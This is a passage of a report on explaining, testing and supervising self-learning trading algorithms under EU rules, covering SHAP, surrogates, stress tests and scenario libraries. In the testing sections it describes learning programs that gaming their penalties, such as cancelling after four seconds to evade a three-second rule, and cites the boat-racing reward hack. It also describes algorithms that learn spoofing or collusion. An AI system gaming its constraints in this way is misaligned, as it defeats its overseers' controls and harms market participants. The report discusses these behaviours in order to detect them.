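Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise on explainability for banks and insurers. They observe that model-risk guidelines usually set stricter requirements for riskier models, and that complexity raises a model's risk rating. Explainability therefore matters most for complex models, which are the hardest to explain. A strict explainability rule could prevent firms from using models that manage risk or serve clients better.

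A supervisor could first require developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, the supervisor could waive part of the explainability standard. The waiver would cover only models that fall short of the standard by a limited amount, and the supervisor would consider how risky their use is. In return, the firm would monitor the model's outputs continuously and often test whether they are stable and repeatable, sometimes with outside testers. It might also need stronger data governance and human oversight, circuit breakers that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions, and the ability to stop using the model quickly.

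The proposal would work better for a price forecast than for a program that chooses its own orders. A firm can measure whether one forecast is more accurate than another. But if a reinforcement-learning program earns higher profits, they may come from manipulation, and the firm may be unable to tell without an explanation. The social benefit is also less obvious in trading, because a slightly faster or more accurate forecast may mainly move profit from one trading firm to another.

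Repeatability tests also need adapting, because a self-modifying algorithm is supposed to give different answers after retraining. A firm would have to test each saved version for repeatability and separately check how much the answers change between versions.

The paper gives its authors' views, not those of the BIS. RTS 6 contains no procedure for such a waiver, and a trading firm in the EU would have little to offer in exchange for one, because RTS 6 already requires it to monitor its algorithms in real time, limit their orders and be able to cancel all those orders at once.

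## Methods for explaining a trading decision, and their limits

A firm that has to explain a trade can either use a model people can interpret directly or apply a separate explanation method to an opaque one. The common methods provide different information, so the choice depends on what a compliance officer or supervisor wants to know.

| Method | What it produces | Question it helps to answer |
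|---|---|---|
| Readable model | A formula or a short set of rules | How does the algorithm behave, in general and in this case? |
| Shapley values | Each input's share of one forecast | Which inputs drove this forecast? |
| Local surrogate | A simple model that imitates the original near one case | Which small changes in the market would have moved this forecast? |
| Global surrogate | A simple model that imitates the original everywhere | What, roughly, is the strategy? |
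| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision | What prompted this order or cancellation? |
| Expected outcomes | The results likely to follow an action | What did the algorithm stand to gain from this order? |

### Models simple enough to read

The two-feature regression from the start of the report needs no separate explanation, because anyone can multiply its weights by its inputs. But in a linear model each input can only push the weighted sum in proportion to its size. An additive model relaxes this by replacing each weight with a curve:

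forecast = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The curve for order-book imbalance might rise steeply at first and then level off. A reviewer can inspect one curve at a time and compare the old and new curves after retraining. Some additive models also include a surface for each important pair of inputs, which a reviewer can view as a contour map.

Additive models are not always readable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular methods learn surfaces too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike restricted each surface to a simple bell-like shape and still matched the accuracy of standard additive models on six benchmarks. The firm also has to limit the number of surfaces, because a model with 500 inputs has 124,750 possible pairs.

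### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, applies his idea to models by treating the inputs as players and the forecast as the winnings. Let n be the number of inputs and v(S) the forecast when only the inputs in the set S are known. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

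where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when input i joins the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is the average change over every order in which the inputs could join.

Suppose a model predicts a price move of 0 cents with no inputs, 2 cents with order-book imbalance alone, 1 cent with the price trend alone and 5 cents with both. Two inputs can join in two orders:

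| Order of joining | Credit to imbalance | Credit to trend |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Trend first | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The credits of 3 and 2 cents add up to the forecast of 5 cents. The inputs' separate effects total only 3 cents, and the formula splits the remaining 2 cents equally between them. Someone who sees only the credits cannot tell this model from one in which the two inputs work independently.

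A compliance officer can use Shapley values to see which inputs drove a suspicious forecast. Averaging their absolute values over many forecasts gives a general ranking of the inputs. Shapley values for a forecast do not explain the rules that turn it into an order.

### When inputs overlap

Now suppose two inputs are nearly identical, such as the imbalance measured over one second and over 1.1 seconds. Each gives 4 cents alone, and both together still give 4. Whichever joins first is credited with 4 and the other with nothing, so each averages 2. The list of credits then shows two moderate influences instead of the single driver behind them.

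Trading models often have hundreds of overlapping inputs, which makes the problem worse. If ten inputs carry the same 4-cent signal, each is credited with 0.4 cents. An unrelated input that adds 1 cent then ranks first, although the shared signal adds 4. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) warns that a whole group of correlated inputs can miss the top ten in this way, and suggests adding up the credit within each group, which here would give the group its full 4 cents. The firm should define the groups in advance, because explanations would be hard to compare if the groups changed from one forecast to the next.

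The result also depends on how the method fills in unknown inputs. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the method substitutes values from a reference sample. If those values must fit the known inputs, one near-copy reveals the other, and each alone gives 4 cents. Many tools instead draw the missing values independently of the known inputs, and the credit then goes to whichever copy the model uses. If retraining switched the model from the first copy to the second, its forecasts would barely change, but all the credit would move to a different input. A shift in Shapley values after retraining is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not prove that the algorithm trades differently.

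### Local and global surrogates

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The best-known local method, LIME, generates many slightly altered versions of one market situation, runs the original model on each and fits a surrogate, often a linear model, to the results. The surrogate's slopes show which small changes would have moved the forecast.

The slopes describe the surrogate, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) advises checking how closely the surrogate follows the original model near the case being explained. LIME draws its altered versions at random, so a second run can give a different answer. In a controlled comparison, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. A firm can make the answer repeatable by using the same random numbers each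 time, but that does not make it more accurate.

A global surrogate imitates the model across all situations and can give compliance staff the general understanding that RTS 6 requires. As with the replay set, high overall agreement with the model can hide errors in the situations that matter most, so the firm should report agreement separately for calm and stressed markets.

### Counterfactuals

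A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. The two-feature regression bought because 2 × 0.4 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.5 was above zero. It would not have bought if the surplus of buy orders had been 0.15 or less with the same price trend, or if the trend had been −0.27 with the same surplus. Both explanations are correct, so a firm that gives only one has chosen which cause to emphasise.

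Counterfactuals are well suited to investigating suspected spoofing. Besides rerunning the decision without the fall in a related future's price, as described earlier, the firm can rerun it without the small sale that preceded the cancellation. If the bid then stays in place, the sale probably prompted the cancellation, as an investigator would expect from a spoofer.

A counterfactual must describe a situation that could occur. Changing only the order-book imbalance is unrealistic if 50 other inputs use the same queue sizes, so the firm should change the order book itself and recalculate all the inputs. Any altered prices must also form a plausible sequence, because successive prices depend on each other. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for time series often produce invalid or implausible counterfactuals. Its method improved plausibility by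 18.7%, but the tests used radar gestures and handwriting, which are more regular than markets.

### Explaining a policy learned by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning program learns a policy, which assigns an action to each state of the market. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, trained such a program on order-book data to buy one unit, sell one short or do nothing. Importance scores for its inputs helped little because they suggested that most of the inputs mattered. The researchers then fitted a linear surrogate to the policy, giving extra weight to the decisions that most affected the reward. The surrogate revealed a simple rule, which was to buy if more shares were waiting at the best bid than at the best ask, and to sell short if fewer were.

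A supervisor could understand that rule at once and see its main weakness, which is that the test in which it was profitable ignored transaction costs. The researchers acknowledge that a linear surrogate may miss more complex behaviour. If a policy places a large bid, sells and then cancels the bid, the surrogate may not reveal the plan. Decision trees can represent more complicated rules. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts a neural policy into a tree and removes branches step by step, measuring how much each simplification reduces the reward.

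*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains a single action by the outcomes expected to follow it, and compares them with the outcomes of other actions. The method is not specific to trading, but the spoofing example from earlier in the report shows why it could be useful there. The large bid was worth €0.10 in the first step and €0.18 in the second, against €0.10 in each step for two ordinary offers. The bid's whole advantage came from the sale that followed it. An investigator would learn more from that than from a list of the inputs behind the bid.

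### Looking inside the network

Some researchers try to trace the computations inside a neural network, and in finance they have mostly studied language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applied several such techniques to the language models GPT-2 and Gemma. One, the sparse autoencoder, separates overlapping signals inside a network into features that people may be able to name. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) comes closer to trading because it examines a sequence model applied to market data. For now this work is more useful to developers than to compliance staff, because finding a recognisable feature inside a network does not explain why an algorithm placed a particular order.

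### Whether explanations are faithful and consistent

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model uses. Researchers usually test this by replacing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with typical values. If the output hardly changes, the explanation was wrong. Some of the most detailed recent tests in finance use payment fraud data.

Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, compared explanations for several models trained on 590,540 online payments. They ranked the inputs on 30 resampled sets of data and measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. SHAP scored 0.99 for XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, but only 0.50 for an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. In a test of the five highest-ranked inputs, the LSTM's explanation did hardly better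 than a random choice of inputs. The explanations for a third model, a graph neural network, scored 1.00 but were less faithful than XGBoost's, so agreement between rankings does not show that an explanation is correct.

Two ways of estimating SHAP values for the same LSTM produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.49. A firm that uses SHAP therefore has to record the estimator and the reference sample as well, so that others can repeat the analysis.

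Different methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5. It argues that many such disagreements are only apparent, because the methods calculate different things. Before concluding that two methods conflict, a firm should check that both explain the same output, use the same reference values and have run for long enough to give precise results. According to *XALIGN* (2026), agreement between methods makes it less likely that one technique produced the explanation by accident, but does not show that the relationship the model learned is correct.

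A firm under investigation could try several explanation methods and submit whichever result looks most innocent. Supervisors can guard against this by asking firms to choose their method before an incident. They should also ask for explanations of several similar orders. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows a model in which age raised the prediction for some people and lowered it for others of almost the same age, so a single SHAP value was a poor guide to how the model worked.

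The evidence from order books is somewhat more encouraging. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) found that the same few inputs mattered most for different crypto assets, and that their effects had the direction market theory predicts. Its SHAP values came from the estimator for tree models, the kind that was most consistent in the fraud study.

### Explanations of a version that no longer runs

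In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used the same payment data and a model that flags unusual transactions to test whether explanations remain valid after retraining. Ozechi trained the original model on the earliest 60% of the payments and newer models on later data, then replaced the five inputs that each explanation ranked highest.

Replacing the five inputs identified by the original model's explanation changed a newer model's score only 72% to 77% as much as replacing the five identified by the newer model's own explanation. The old explanation was still at least 13 times better than a random choice of inputs, and the gap between the old and new explanations did not widen over the four periods. An outdated explanation may be good enough for a first look at an alert, but an official answer about a particular order needs an explanation from the model version that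 sent the order.

Ozechi also found that explanations of the unchanged original model became 9% less faithful over the four periods. This result is harder to interpret because the model's decisions meanwhile came to depend on more inputs, so any five inputs would matter less even if the explanation still picked the right ones. Ozechi recommends monitoring faithfulness separately from accuracy, although the two declined together in this experiment.

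Accuracy is not a sufficient check after retraining, because models with similar errors can rely on different parts of the data. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) forecast the volatility of S&P 500 shares, or how much their prices fluctuate. They combined four types of neural network with three training methods and trained each combination 13 times. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 had statistically indistinguishable errors, but SHAP showed that the networks relied on different parts of the past 100 days. The LSTM network relied mainly on recent days when trained with one method, but gave much more weight to the middle of the period when trained with another.

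These differences affected trading. When the researchers used the forecasts to choose shares, two networks earned almost the same return for the risk taken, but one replaced 16.3% of its portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. The comparison included the networks' training data, so it is weak evidence of future profits. The researchers also deliberately changed the training method, which would not normally happen in nightly retraining. Repeated training with the same method still produced different forecasts, though they usually differed less.

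*Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes explaining the update by subtracting each input's old contribution from its new one. In the two-feature regression, the difference is −0.6 for the surplus of buy orders and zero for the trend, so the surplus accounts for the whole change from buying to not buying. When inputs overlap, the firm should group them and subtract each group's old total from its new one. Otherwise, credit that moves between near-identical inputs will look like a change of strategy.

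### Time and cost

Exact Shapley values require a forecast for every combination of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and 40 have about 1.1 trillion. Practical tools therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations or use the structure of the model. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) notes that TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for decision trees, avoids this exponential growth.

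Even a fast estimate is slow for electronic markets. *FINN-GL* (2025) reports that order-book events in high-frequency trading occur nanoseconds to microseconds apart. Uddin and Aziz's system, which calculates SHAP values for two models and compares them, added about 1,200 microseconds to each transaction. A high-frequency trader would normally have to calculate explanations after the trade, too late to help anyone stop the order.

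At that speed, one machine could explain ten million orders in about three hours and 20 minutes. A firm could do this overnight, but nobody would read most of the results. It makes more sense to explain the orders that trigger an alert, plus a random sample. To do this, the firm needs the exact version of the algorithm and the inputs behind each order. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), a study of volatility forecasts, offers an example. It calculated SHAP values from saved models, archived them with the forecasts and reference values, and checked that the contributions added up to each forecast.

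### Whether explanations help the people who read them

A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation, even when it was wrong, and did not make their final decisions more accurate.

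Inattention is part of the problem. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found in two studies that participants often spent very little time on the explanations, especially when the system agreed with them. People without experience of AI were easily persuaded to give up a correct answer for a misleading suggestion. Counterfactual explanations may not solve this. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared them with importance scores and with no explanation, and did not confirm the benefits earlier research had found for counterfactuals that give a single alternative value.

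These were general user studies. Compliance officers have more training and a professional reason to be sceptical, but they also have many alerts to process, which encourages quick acceptance. A firm could test whether explanations help its own staff by giving them past orders, some from a version of the algorithm with a deliberate fault, and comparing how many of the faults they find with and without the explanations.

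### Whether readable models are less accurate

Firms often defend opaque models by arguing that readable ones forecast less accurately. Uddin and Aziz's fraud detection tests offer some support for this. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a logistic regression scored 0.82, XGBoost 0.87 and a graph neural network 0.92.

In other studies, the accuracy gap between opaque and readable models is small or absent. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which the best opaque model was on average less than 5% more accurate than the main readable one. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues report that their additive model ranked in the top third on a large benchmark, and that the additive structure helped when the test data differed from the training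 data, as often happens in markets. In the volatility study by Cortesi and colleagues, HAR, a linear formula based on average volatility over several past periods, had the lowest error.

The most relevant evidence comes from Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics*. They trained a neural network on trades in ten Nasdaq shares from June 2024 to predict the next price change from the previous 20 trades. It beat a linear model for nine of the ten shares, so simply replacing it with the linear model would usually have cost accuracy. The researchers then used SHAP to find out what the network had learned, and wrote it down as a formula that uses only the latest trade:

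predicted return = α + A tanh(βv) + sign(v) × [C − D tanh(λ|r|)]

Here v is the size of the latest trade, positive if a buyer started it and negative if a seller did, and r is the latest price change. The function tanh rises and then levels off, so a very large trade has little more effect than a large one. If the price has not moved yet, the last term pushes the forecast in the direction of the trade, but after a large move it pushes the other way, because D is greater than C.

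This six-parameter formula predicted returns better than the linear model for all ten shares and better than the network for seven. For Cisco, the linear model explained 7.6% of the variation in returns, the network 9.8% and the formula 11.6%. These results weaken the claim that a model must be opaque to be accurate, and they suggest that a firm should have to show, on its own data, that an opaque model does better. The study covers only one month and two kinds of input, so some trading models may have no readable substitute that is equally accurate.

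The approach has a drawback for self-modifying algorithms, because re-estimating the six parameters every night does not change the shape of the formula. If the market starts to behave in a way the formula cannot express, the firm will need to train a flexible model again to find a better formula. It could keep such a model running without letting it trade, and review the formula whenever the model's forecasts become clearly more accurate than the formula's.

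## Testing an algorithm that keeps learning

A firm has to run the next version of an algorithm somewhere safe to see how it will trade, because an accurate explanation of past orders does not show this. RTS 6 requires several tests, most of them before release. It does not mention learning, so a firm with a self-modifying algorithm must also work out how to test behaviour that training can change.

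### The tests before release

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, Article 5 requires it to set out its development and testing methods. These must cover design, performance, record-keeping and approval, and assign responsibilities and resources. They must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with RTS 6 and follows each trading venue's rules. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets without contributing to disorderly trading, and the firm must be able to switch it off in those conditions if necessary. A person designated by senior management then authorises the deployment or update.

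A firm can test an algorithm for unintended behaviour only if it has written down what it intends the algorithm to do. A tester can check whether an algorithm "never holds more than 1,000 shares and withdraws its quotes when the data feed stops". A specification such as "earns a profit by making markets" is too vague because it rules out almost no behaviour and would allow spoofing.

Under Article 6, the firm must run a conformance test to check that the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's order-matching rules and processes the venue's data correctly. For example, if the venue fills 60 shares of a 100-share order, the algorithm should record that 40 are still waiting. The firm must repeat the test before a material update and whenever the venue materially changes its systems. Most of the ten British firms that the FCA reviewed in 2025 complied, and some ran many more tests than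 the venue required. But a spoofing program can pass every conformance test, because its orders are technically correct.

Article 7 requires a test environment separate from live trading. The firm may use its own or one provided by a venue, broker or vendor, but it stays responsible for the testing. The separation has to work in both directions, because a test order that reaches the exchange is a real order, and if simulated prices reach the live training database, the model will learn from prices that never occurred in the market.

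A firm cannot test in advance what an algorithm will learn while trading. It can, however, let copies of the algorithm learn in the test environment under many different conditions and see how they behave.

Finally, before releasing the algorithm, the firm must set limits on its orders, positions, instruments and venues. The European Commission states in a recital that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should monitor the algorithm more intensively at first, even if it has already run successfully elsewhere. Firms in the FCA's review released algorithms in phases and closely examined small pilot trades. Such trades reveal technical faults well, but testing an algorithm with a limit of 100 shares per order reveals little about how it would behave with 10,000. The firm should therefore raise the limits in steps and examine the algorithm's behaviour at each step.

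### Stress tests at twice the peak

As part of its annual self-assessment, a firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Article 10 does not specify whether to measure these peaks by the second or by the day, and the choice can make a large difference to the test load.

Suppose the Amsterdam firm's busiest day had 400 million messages, and its busiest second had 60,000. Doubling the daily figure gives 800 million messages. Spread evenly over a trading day of eight and a half hours, that is about 26,000 a second, less than half the rate the system has already handled. Doubling the busiest second gives a much harder test of 120,000 messages a second. The firm should run both tests, because a system can handle a short burst and still run out of storage over a full day.

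If the system can process only 100,000 messages a second, the harder test adds 20,000 to the queue every second. After five seconds, 100,000 messages are waiting, and the algorithm is working with prices that are one second old. A model that forecasts the price one second ahead is then forecasting the current price. The system has not crashed, so the firm will notice the problem only if it measures delays.

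The trading test would use 180,000 trades in a day. ESMA recognises that this test is harder to arrange than a message test, because it covers the full cycle from generating an order to processing the completed trade. ESMA asks for evidence that gives "a reasonable level of assurance".

The tests must also include the firm's controls, such as kill functionality and market abuse surveillance. For example, the European Commission requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event, so the firm should check that alerts still arrive in time at double the load. ESMA expects separate tests of pre-trade controls before deployment, after a major change to an algorithm that contains them, and after any event that suggests they may not be working.

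Retraining can make the historical peak in message volume a poor guide for testing. If a new version revises its quotes three times as often as the old one, it may exceed twice that peak on an ordinary busy day. The test is also easy to pass if the previous six months were calm.

Article 10 mainly concerns capacity. Article 5 covers whether the algorithm trades sensibly in a crisis. Some firms in the FCA's review tested this with past periods of stress, others with invented scenarios, and some with both. Using both makes sense because the next crisis may not resemble past ones.

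### Why the evidence has to come from behaviour

Testing an algorithm that keeps learning is difficult mainly because a firm must rule out unintended behaviour in a model whose behaviour it may be unable to predict. The AFM pointed out in 2023 that the model's output may be the only evidence the firm has.

The firm also cannot test every situation. A model with only 40 features, each of which can be low, medium or high, has 3⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 12 quintillion. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about 385,000 years. The firm therefore has to test a sample and work out how much it can conclude from the results.

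Suppose the firm gives the algorithm n independent opportunities to manipulate the market and it takes none of them. If its true rate of manipulation is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 trials without manipulation, the firm can be 95% confident that the algorithm's rate of manipulation is below about 0.03%. If the live market offers 100,000 opportunities to manipulate a day, that still allows for up to about 30 manipulative episodes. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble live trading, which is usually the weaker point.

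### What a replay leaves out

A backtest can reveal programming errors and poor forecasts, and it is reasonably reliable unless the algorithm's orders are large enough to move the price.

Suppose an order book offers 1,000 shares at €10.02, 1,500 at €10.03 and 2,500 at €10.04. The algorithm buys 1,000 shares a second for five seconds. The recorded data don't include these purchases, so a simple replay offers the same 1,000 shares at €10.02 every second. The algorithm pays €10.02 for all 5,000 shares, sells them at €10.03 and earns €50. In a live market where no new sell orders arrived, it would pay an average of €10.033 and lose €15 on the same sale.

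A better backtest removes the shares the algorithm has bought and adds an estimate of its effect on the price. But the recorded traders were responding to a market without the algorithm's orders, so the recording cannot show whether a large bid would have attracted other buyers.

### What reactive simulators add

A reactive simulator combines an artificial exchange with simulated traders that respond to the algorithm's orders. The traders may follow rules written by people, like the 900 in Mizuta's manipulation experiment, or a model trained on recorded orders can generate the next order from the current state of the order book. A firm can use either kind to test whether its algorithm profits by provoking reactions from other traders.

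Simulation results depend on how the simulated traders respond to the algorithm's orders. A firm usually adjusts a simulator until its spreads, volatility and volumes resemble those of the real market, but this does not show how traders would react to an unusual order. Two simulators could reproduce an ordinary trading day equally well even if the traders follow order-book imbalance in only one of them, and spoofing would be profitable only in that one.

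Such an assumption can determine the test's result. Cartea and his co-authors derived conditions under which spoofing is profitable, and for Cisco and Intel those conditions held only if large orders usually tilted the order book. A simulator in which large orders tilt the book too rarely might therefore pass a program that would spoof in a more responsive market. The firm should run the test across a range of plausible market reactions and report where the result changes.

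Random price movements can also hide manipulation. This may be why the strategy learned in the simulations by Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo showed no significant profit at high volatility. In the earlier spoofing example, spoofing earned €0.08 more per attempt than two ordinary offers. If chance affects only whether offers are filled, that difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for significance, after about 260 trials of each plan. It takes about 31,500 trials of each if price movements add random gains and losses with a standard deviation of €5.

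A firm can avoid much of this problem by counting actions instead of profits. A program that repeatedly places a large bid, sells and then cancels the bid fails the test whether or not it makes money.

Simulators also leave out much of what makes real markets difficult. Competitors change their strategies, new firms enter, and news arrives that resembles nothing in the data. Passing a simulated test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one. If the algorithm manipulates a simulated market, the firm knows that it can learn manipulation and has to find out whether real conditions would allow it.

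### Tests for manipulation and collusion

A scenario library is a collection of situations designed to mislead an algorithm or trigger misconduct. The AFM's 2023 study lists several known forms of manipulation that a firm could use as a starting point. One is "pinging", in which a trader sends and cancels many small orders to make others reveal their intentions.

| Scenario | What the tester does | Sign of a problem |
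|---|---|---|
| Responsive order book | Makes simulated traders follow large orders | The algorithm places a large bid, sells, then cancels |
| Spoofing by a rival | Adds and removes large bids | The algorithm keeps buying at inflated prices |
| Pinging | Sends and cancels many small orders | The algorithm reveals that it is working a large order |
| False news | Sends a report and retracts it minutes later | The algorithm trades heavily on one unconfirmed source |
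| Missing market makers | Removes most bids from the book | The algorithm keeps selling as the price collapses |
| Linked markets | Lets share prices affect option prices | The algorithm accepts losses in the share to profit from the option |

The last scenario matters because a test of one share at a time would miss manipulation spread over several instruments or venues. The AFM warns that a reinforcement-learning program could manipulate markets this way, and that this is harder to detect.

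A fixed library covers only the tricks its designers thought of. To find others, a firm can train an adversarial counterparty, a second program that is rewarded when the trading algorithm loses money. Gensler and Bailey, in a paper the AFM quotes, suggest "adversarial model stress testing" of this general kind. The threat is realistic because trading firms use similar data, so a rival may be able to infer which features influence an algorithm's forecasts. The adversary should have no more money, speed or information than a real rival, or it will mostly find attacks that nobody could carry out.

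The firm should also check that the test can detect spoofing. It can run the test on one program known to spoof and another known not to. If the test fails to distinguish them, a good result for the real algorithm is little evidence that it does not spoof.

Collusion requires several learning programs in the same simulated market. The subject has become more prominent, and in November 2026 the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, as reported by Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. A simple measure compares the programs' average profit with what they would earn under full competition and full cooperation:

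collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cooperative profit − competitive profit)

In the earlier example, two programs made €6 each when they competed and €10 each when they cooperated. If they earn €9 each in the test, the index is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.75, much closer to cooperation than to competition.

The tester can then force one program to trade aggressively for a round. If the others respond by trading aggressively and later become cautious again, they have probably learned a punishment strategy. If they don't respond, a problem is still possible, because the over-pruning bias described earlier can keep profits high without any punishment. The firm should also vary the amount of random trading, since punishment strategies work only when there is fairly little of it.

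A firm has no access to its rivals' programs, but it can test its algorithm against copies of that algorithm. The copies share the same learning errors and may exaggerate the danger, so the firm should also include programs that learn in other ways. It can use the same set-up to check whether the programs all withdraw from the market after a shock.

### Proving that safeguards survive retraining

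Later training can weaken integrity constraints, which are meant to prevent abusive trading, so the AFM wants firms to show that these constraints still work after retraining. Its April 2026 study creates no new duty, but a firm whose retrained algorithm had begun to spoof could hardly claim to meet Article 5.

A constraint can fail while it is still in the code, because a trading program may satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. If a firm penalises cancellations within three seconds, for instance, the program may learn to cancel after four. The AFM describes a similar failure in a program trained to win a boat-racing game, which drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race.

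Changes in the market can also make a penalty too weak, like the €0.50 deduction for a filled bid in the earlier drift example. If q is the chance of selling in a buy-heavy book, spoofing is worth

10% × (€1 − €0.50) + q × €1

This exceeds the €0.20 from two ordinary offers when q is above 15%. The firm approved the algorithm when q was 13%, so a test under the conditions at that time would have found nothing wrong.

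Testing the training process would have revealed the weakness. The firm could have retrained copies of the algorithm in simulated markets where q is 10%, 13%, 16% and 20%. Copies that learned successfully would have started to spoof at 16% and 20%. The firm would then have known that its safeguard depends on market conditions, and that a penalty of more than €1 would be enough for values of q up to 20%.

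A firm has to test the version it plans to release, because training does not always produce the same result. If it retrains the algorithm nightly, a short set of tests may be the only practical option. With 300 independent trials, the firm has about a 95% chance of catching a version that manipulates the market in 1% of cases, but only a 26% chance if the rate is 0.1%. It can run a much larger set at longer intervals and before any material change. ESMA accepts that testing should be proportionate, with more extensive tests for more complex trading.

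A version that fails should stay out of the market until the firm understands why. Retraining until a version passes weakens the test. If each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%.

### How bad testing shows itself

An overfitted strategy does well in a backtest because it matches chance patterns in old data. If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing, a firm that tries 100 of them can expect about five to pass, and the best may look excellent. Warning signs include profits that vanish in live trading and results that depend on one exact setting, such as a strategy that works when it measures the price trend over 37 seconds but not over 36 or 38. A reviewer should ask how many versions the firm tried, including those it discarded. The same problem recurs each time an automatic process picks the best of 100 candidates, which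 may be every night.

Leakage occurs when information from the test data enters training. If a model learns to forecast prices one minute ahead, a training example from 10:00:30 uses the price at 10:01:30. A test that starts at 10:01:00 therefore overlaps with the training data, and the firm should leave at least a minute between the last training example and the start of the test. Automatic retraining can also cause leakage if it adds the replay set or old test scenarios to the training data. A program that is trained and tested in the same simulator may also have learned that simulator's peculiarities. Test results that are consistently much better than live results are a reason to check for leakage.

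A firm sometimes tests a different version of an algorithm from the one it releases. For example, staff might test the algorithm at six in the evening, and a scheduled job might then refit its weights at two in the morning and release the result. The test report is genuine, but it describes a version that never traded. The firm can prevent this by calculating a digital fingerprint of the model's files and settings before the test and again at release, and blocking the release if the two differ.

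A test that no version ever fails also deserves suspicion, especially if nobody has changed its scenarios for years.

### What supervisory reviews have found

Supervisors found weaknesses in testing well before they turned to learning algorithms. In 2021 the AFM reported on a small group of Dutch trading firms and venues. To show that their algorithms did not contribute to disorderly trading, some firms checked that the exchange processed their messages properly, while others relied on pre-trade controls or on surveillance for market manipulation. None of these measures shows how an algorithm reacts when a market becomes disorderly. The AFM told firms to define "disorderly trading conditions" so that they could test for them explicitly. It also expected trading venues to offer a simulation environment for these tests.

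The FCA's 2025 review found that simulation testing varied widely between firms. The better firms devoted considerable resources to it, deliberately chose periods of market stress and quickly added new ones as they occurred. Some ran simulations frequently, not just when they released or materially changed an algorithm, which especially suits one that keeps learning. Some other firms' tests lacked sophistication or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions, and some firms had no formal written testing procedures. The review does not report whether any firm's simulated market reacted to its orders.

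Some firms concentrated on whether their algorithms worked technically and relied mainly on post-trade surveillance to catch conduct risks such as market abuse. The FCA wants firms to consider these risks throughout development and testing, and to test across asset classes where relevant. Its 2018 review had already called for better documentation of testing and more attention to conduct risk.

Relying on surveillance to catch misconduct is particularly risky when a program learns from its own trades. By the time an alert arrives, the program may already have been rewarded for a manipulative trade and become more likely to repeat it. The firm then has to correct what the program has learned as well as stop the trading.

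## Limiting, watching and stopping a live algorithm

Testing covers only a sample of the situations an algorithm will meet, so a firm also has to control the algorithm while it trades. People can approve each order, supervise the trading with the power to intervene, or set limits in advance for a computer to enforce. RTS 6 requires supervision and preset limits, but not human approval of every order.

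People cannot approve every order when an algorithm trades at high speed. A fast algorithm can send 500 orders in one second, and a trader who took two seconds to check each one would need almost 17 minutes to check them all. Supervisors can follow the general pattern of trading, but they usually notice a fault only after some faulty orders have gone out. An automatic limit can stop the first faulty order. It is still a form of human control, because people choose the limit and can do so when they have time to think.

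The European Commission does require individual approval in exceptional cases. If a firm's controls block an order that the firm still wants to send, risk management must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may override its controls only temporarily and for a specific trade. If a trading system shuts down automatically after repeating a strategy too often, a designated member of staff must re-enable it.

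### The five pre-trade controls

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five kinds of automatic check on orders before they reach the market. ESMA expects firms to apply all five to every instrument they trade by algorithm.

| Control | What it blocks | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | A bid of €100 for a share that trades at €10 |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth an unusually large amount | An order for 1,000 shares at €2,000 from an algorithm that took the price for €2 |
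| Maximum order volume | Orders for an unusually large quantity | An order for 1,000,000 shares instead of 10,000 |
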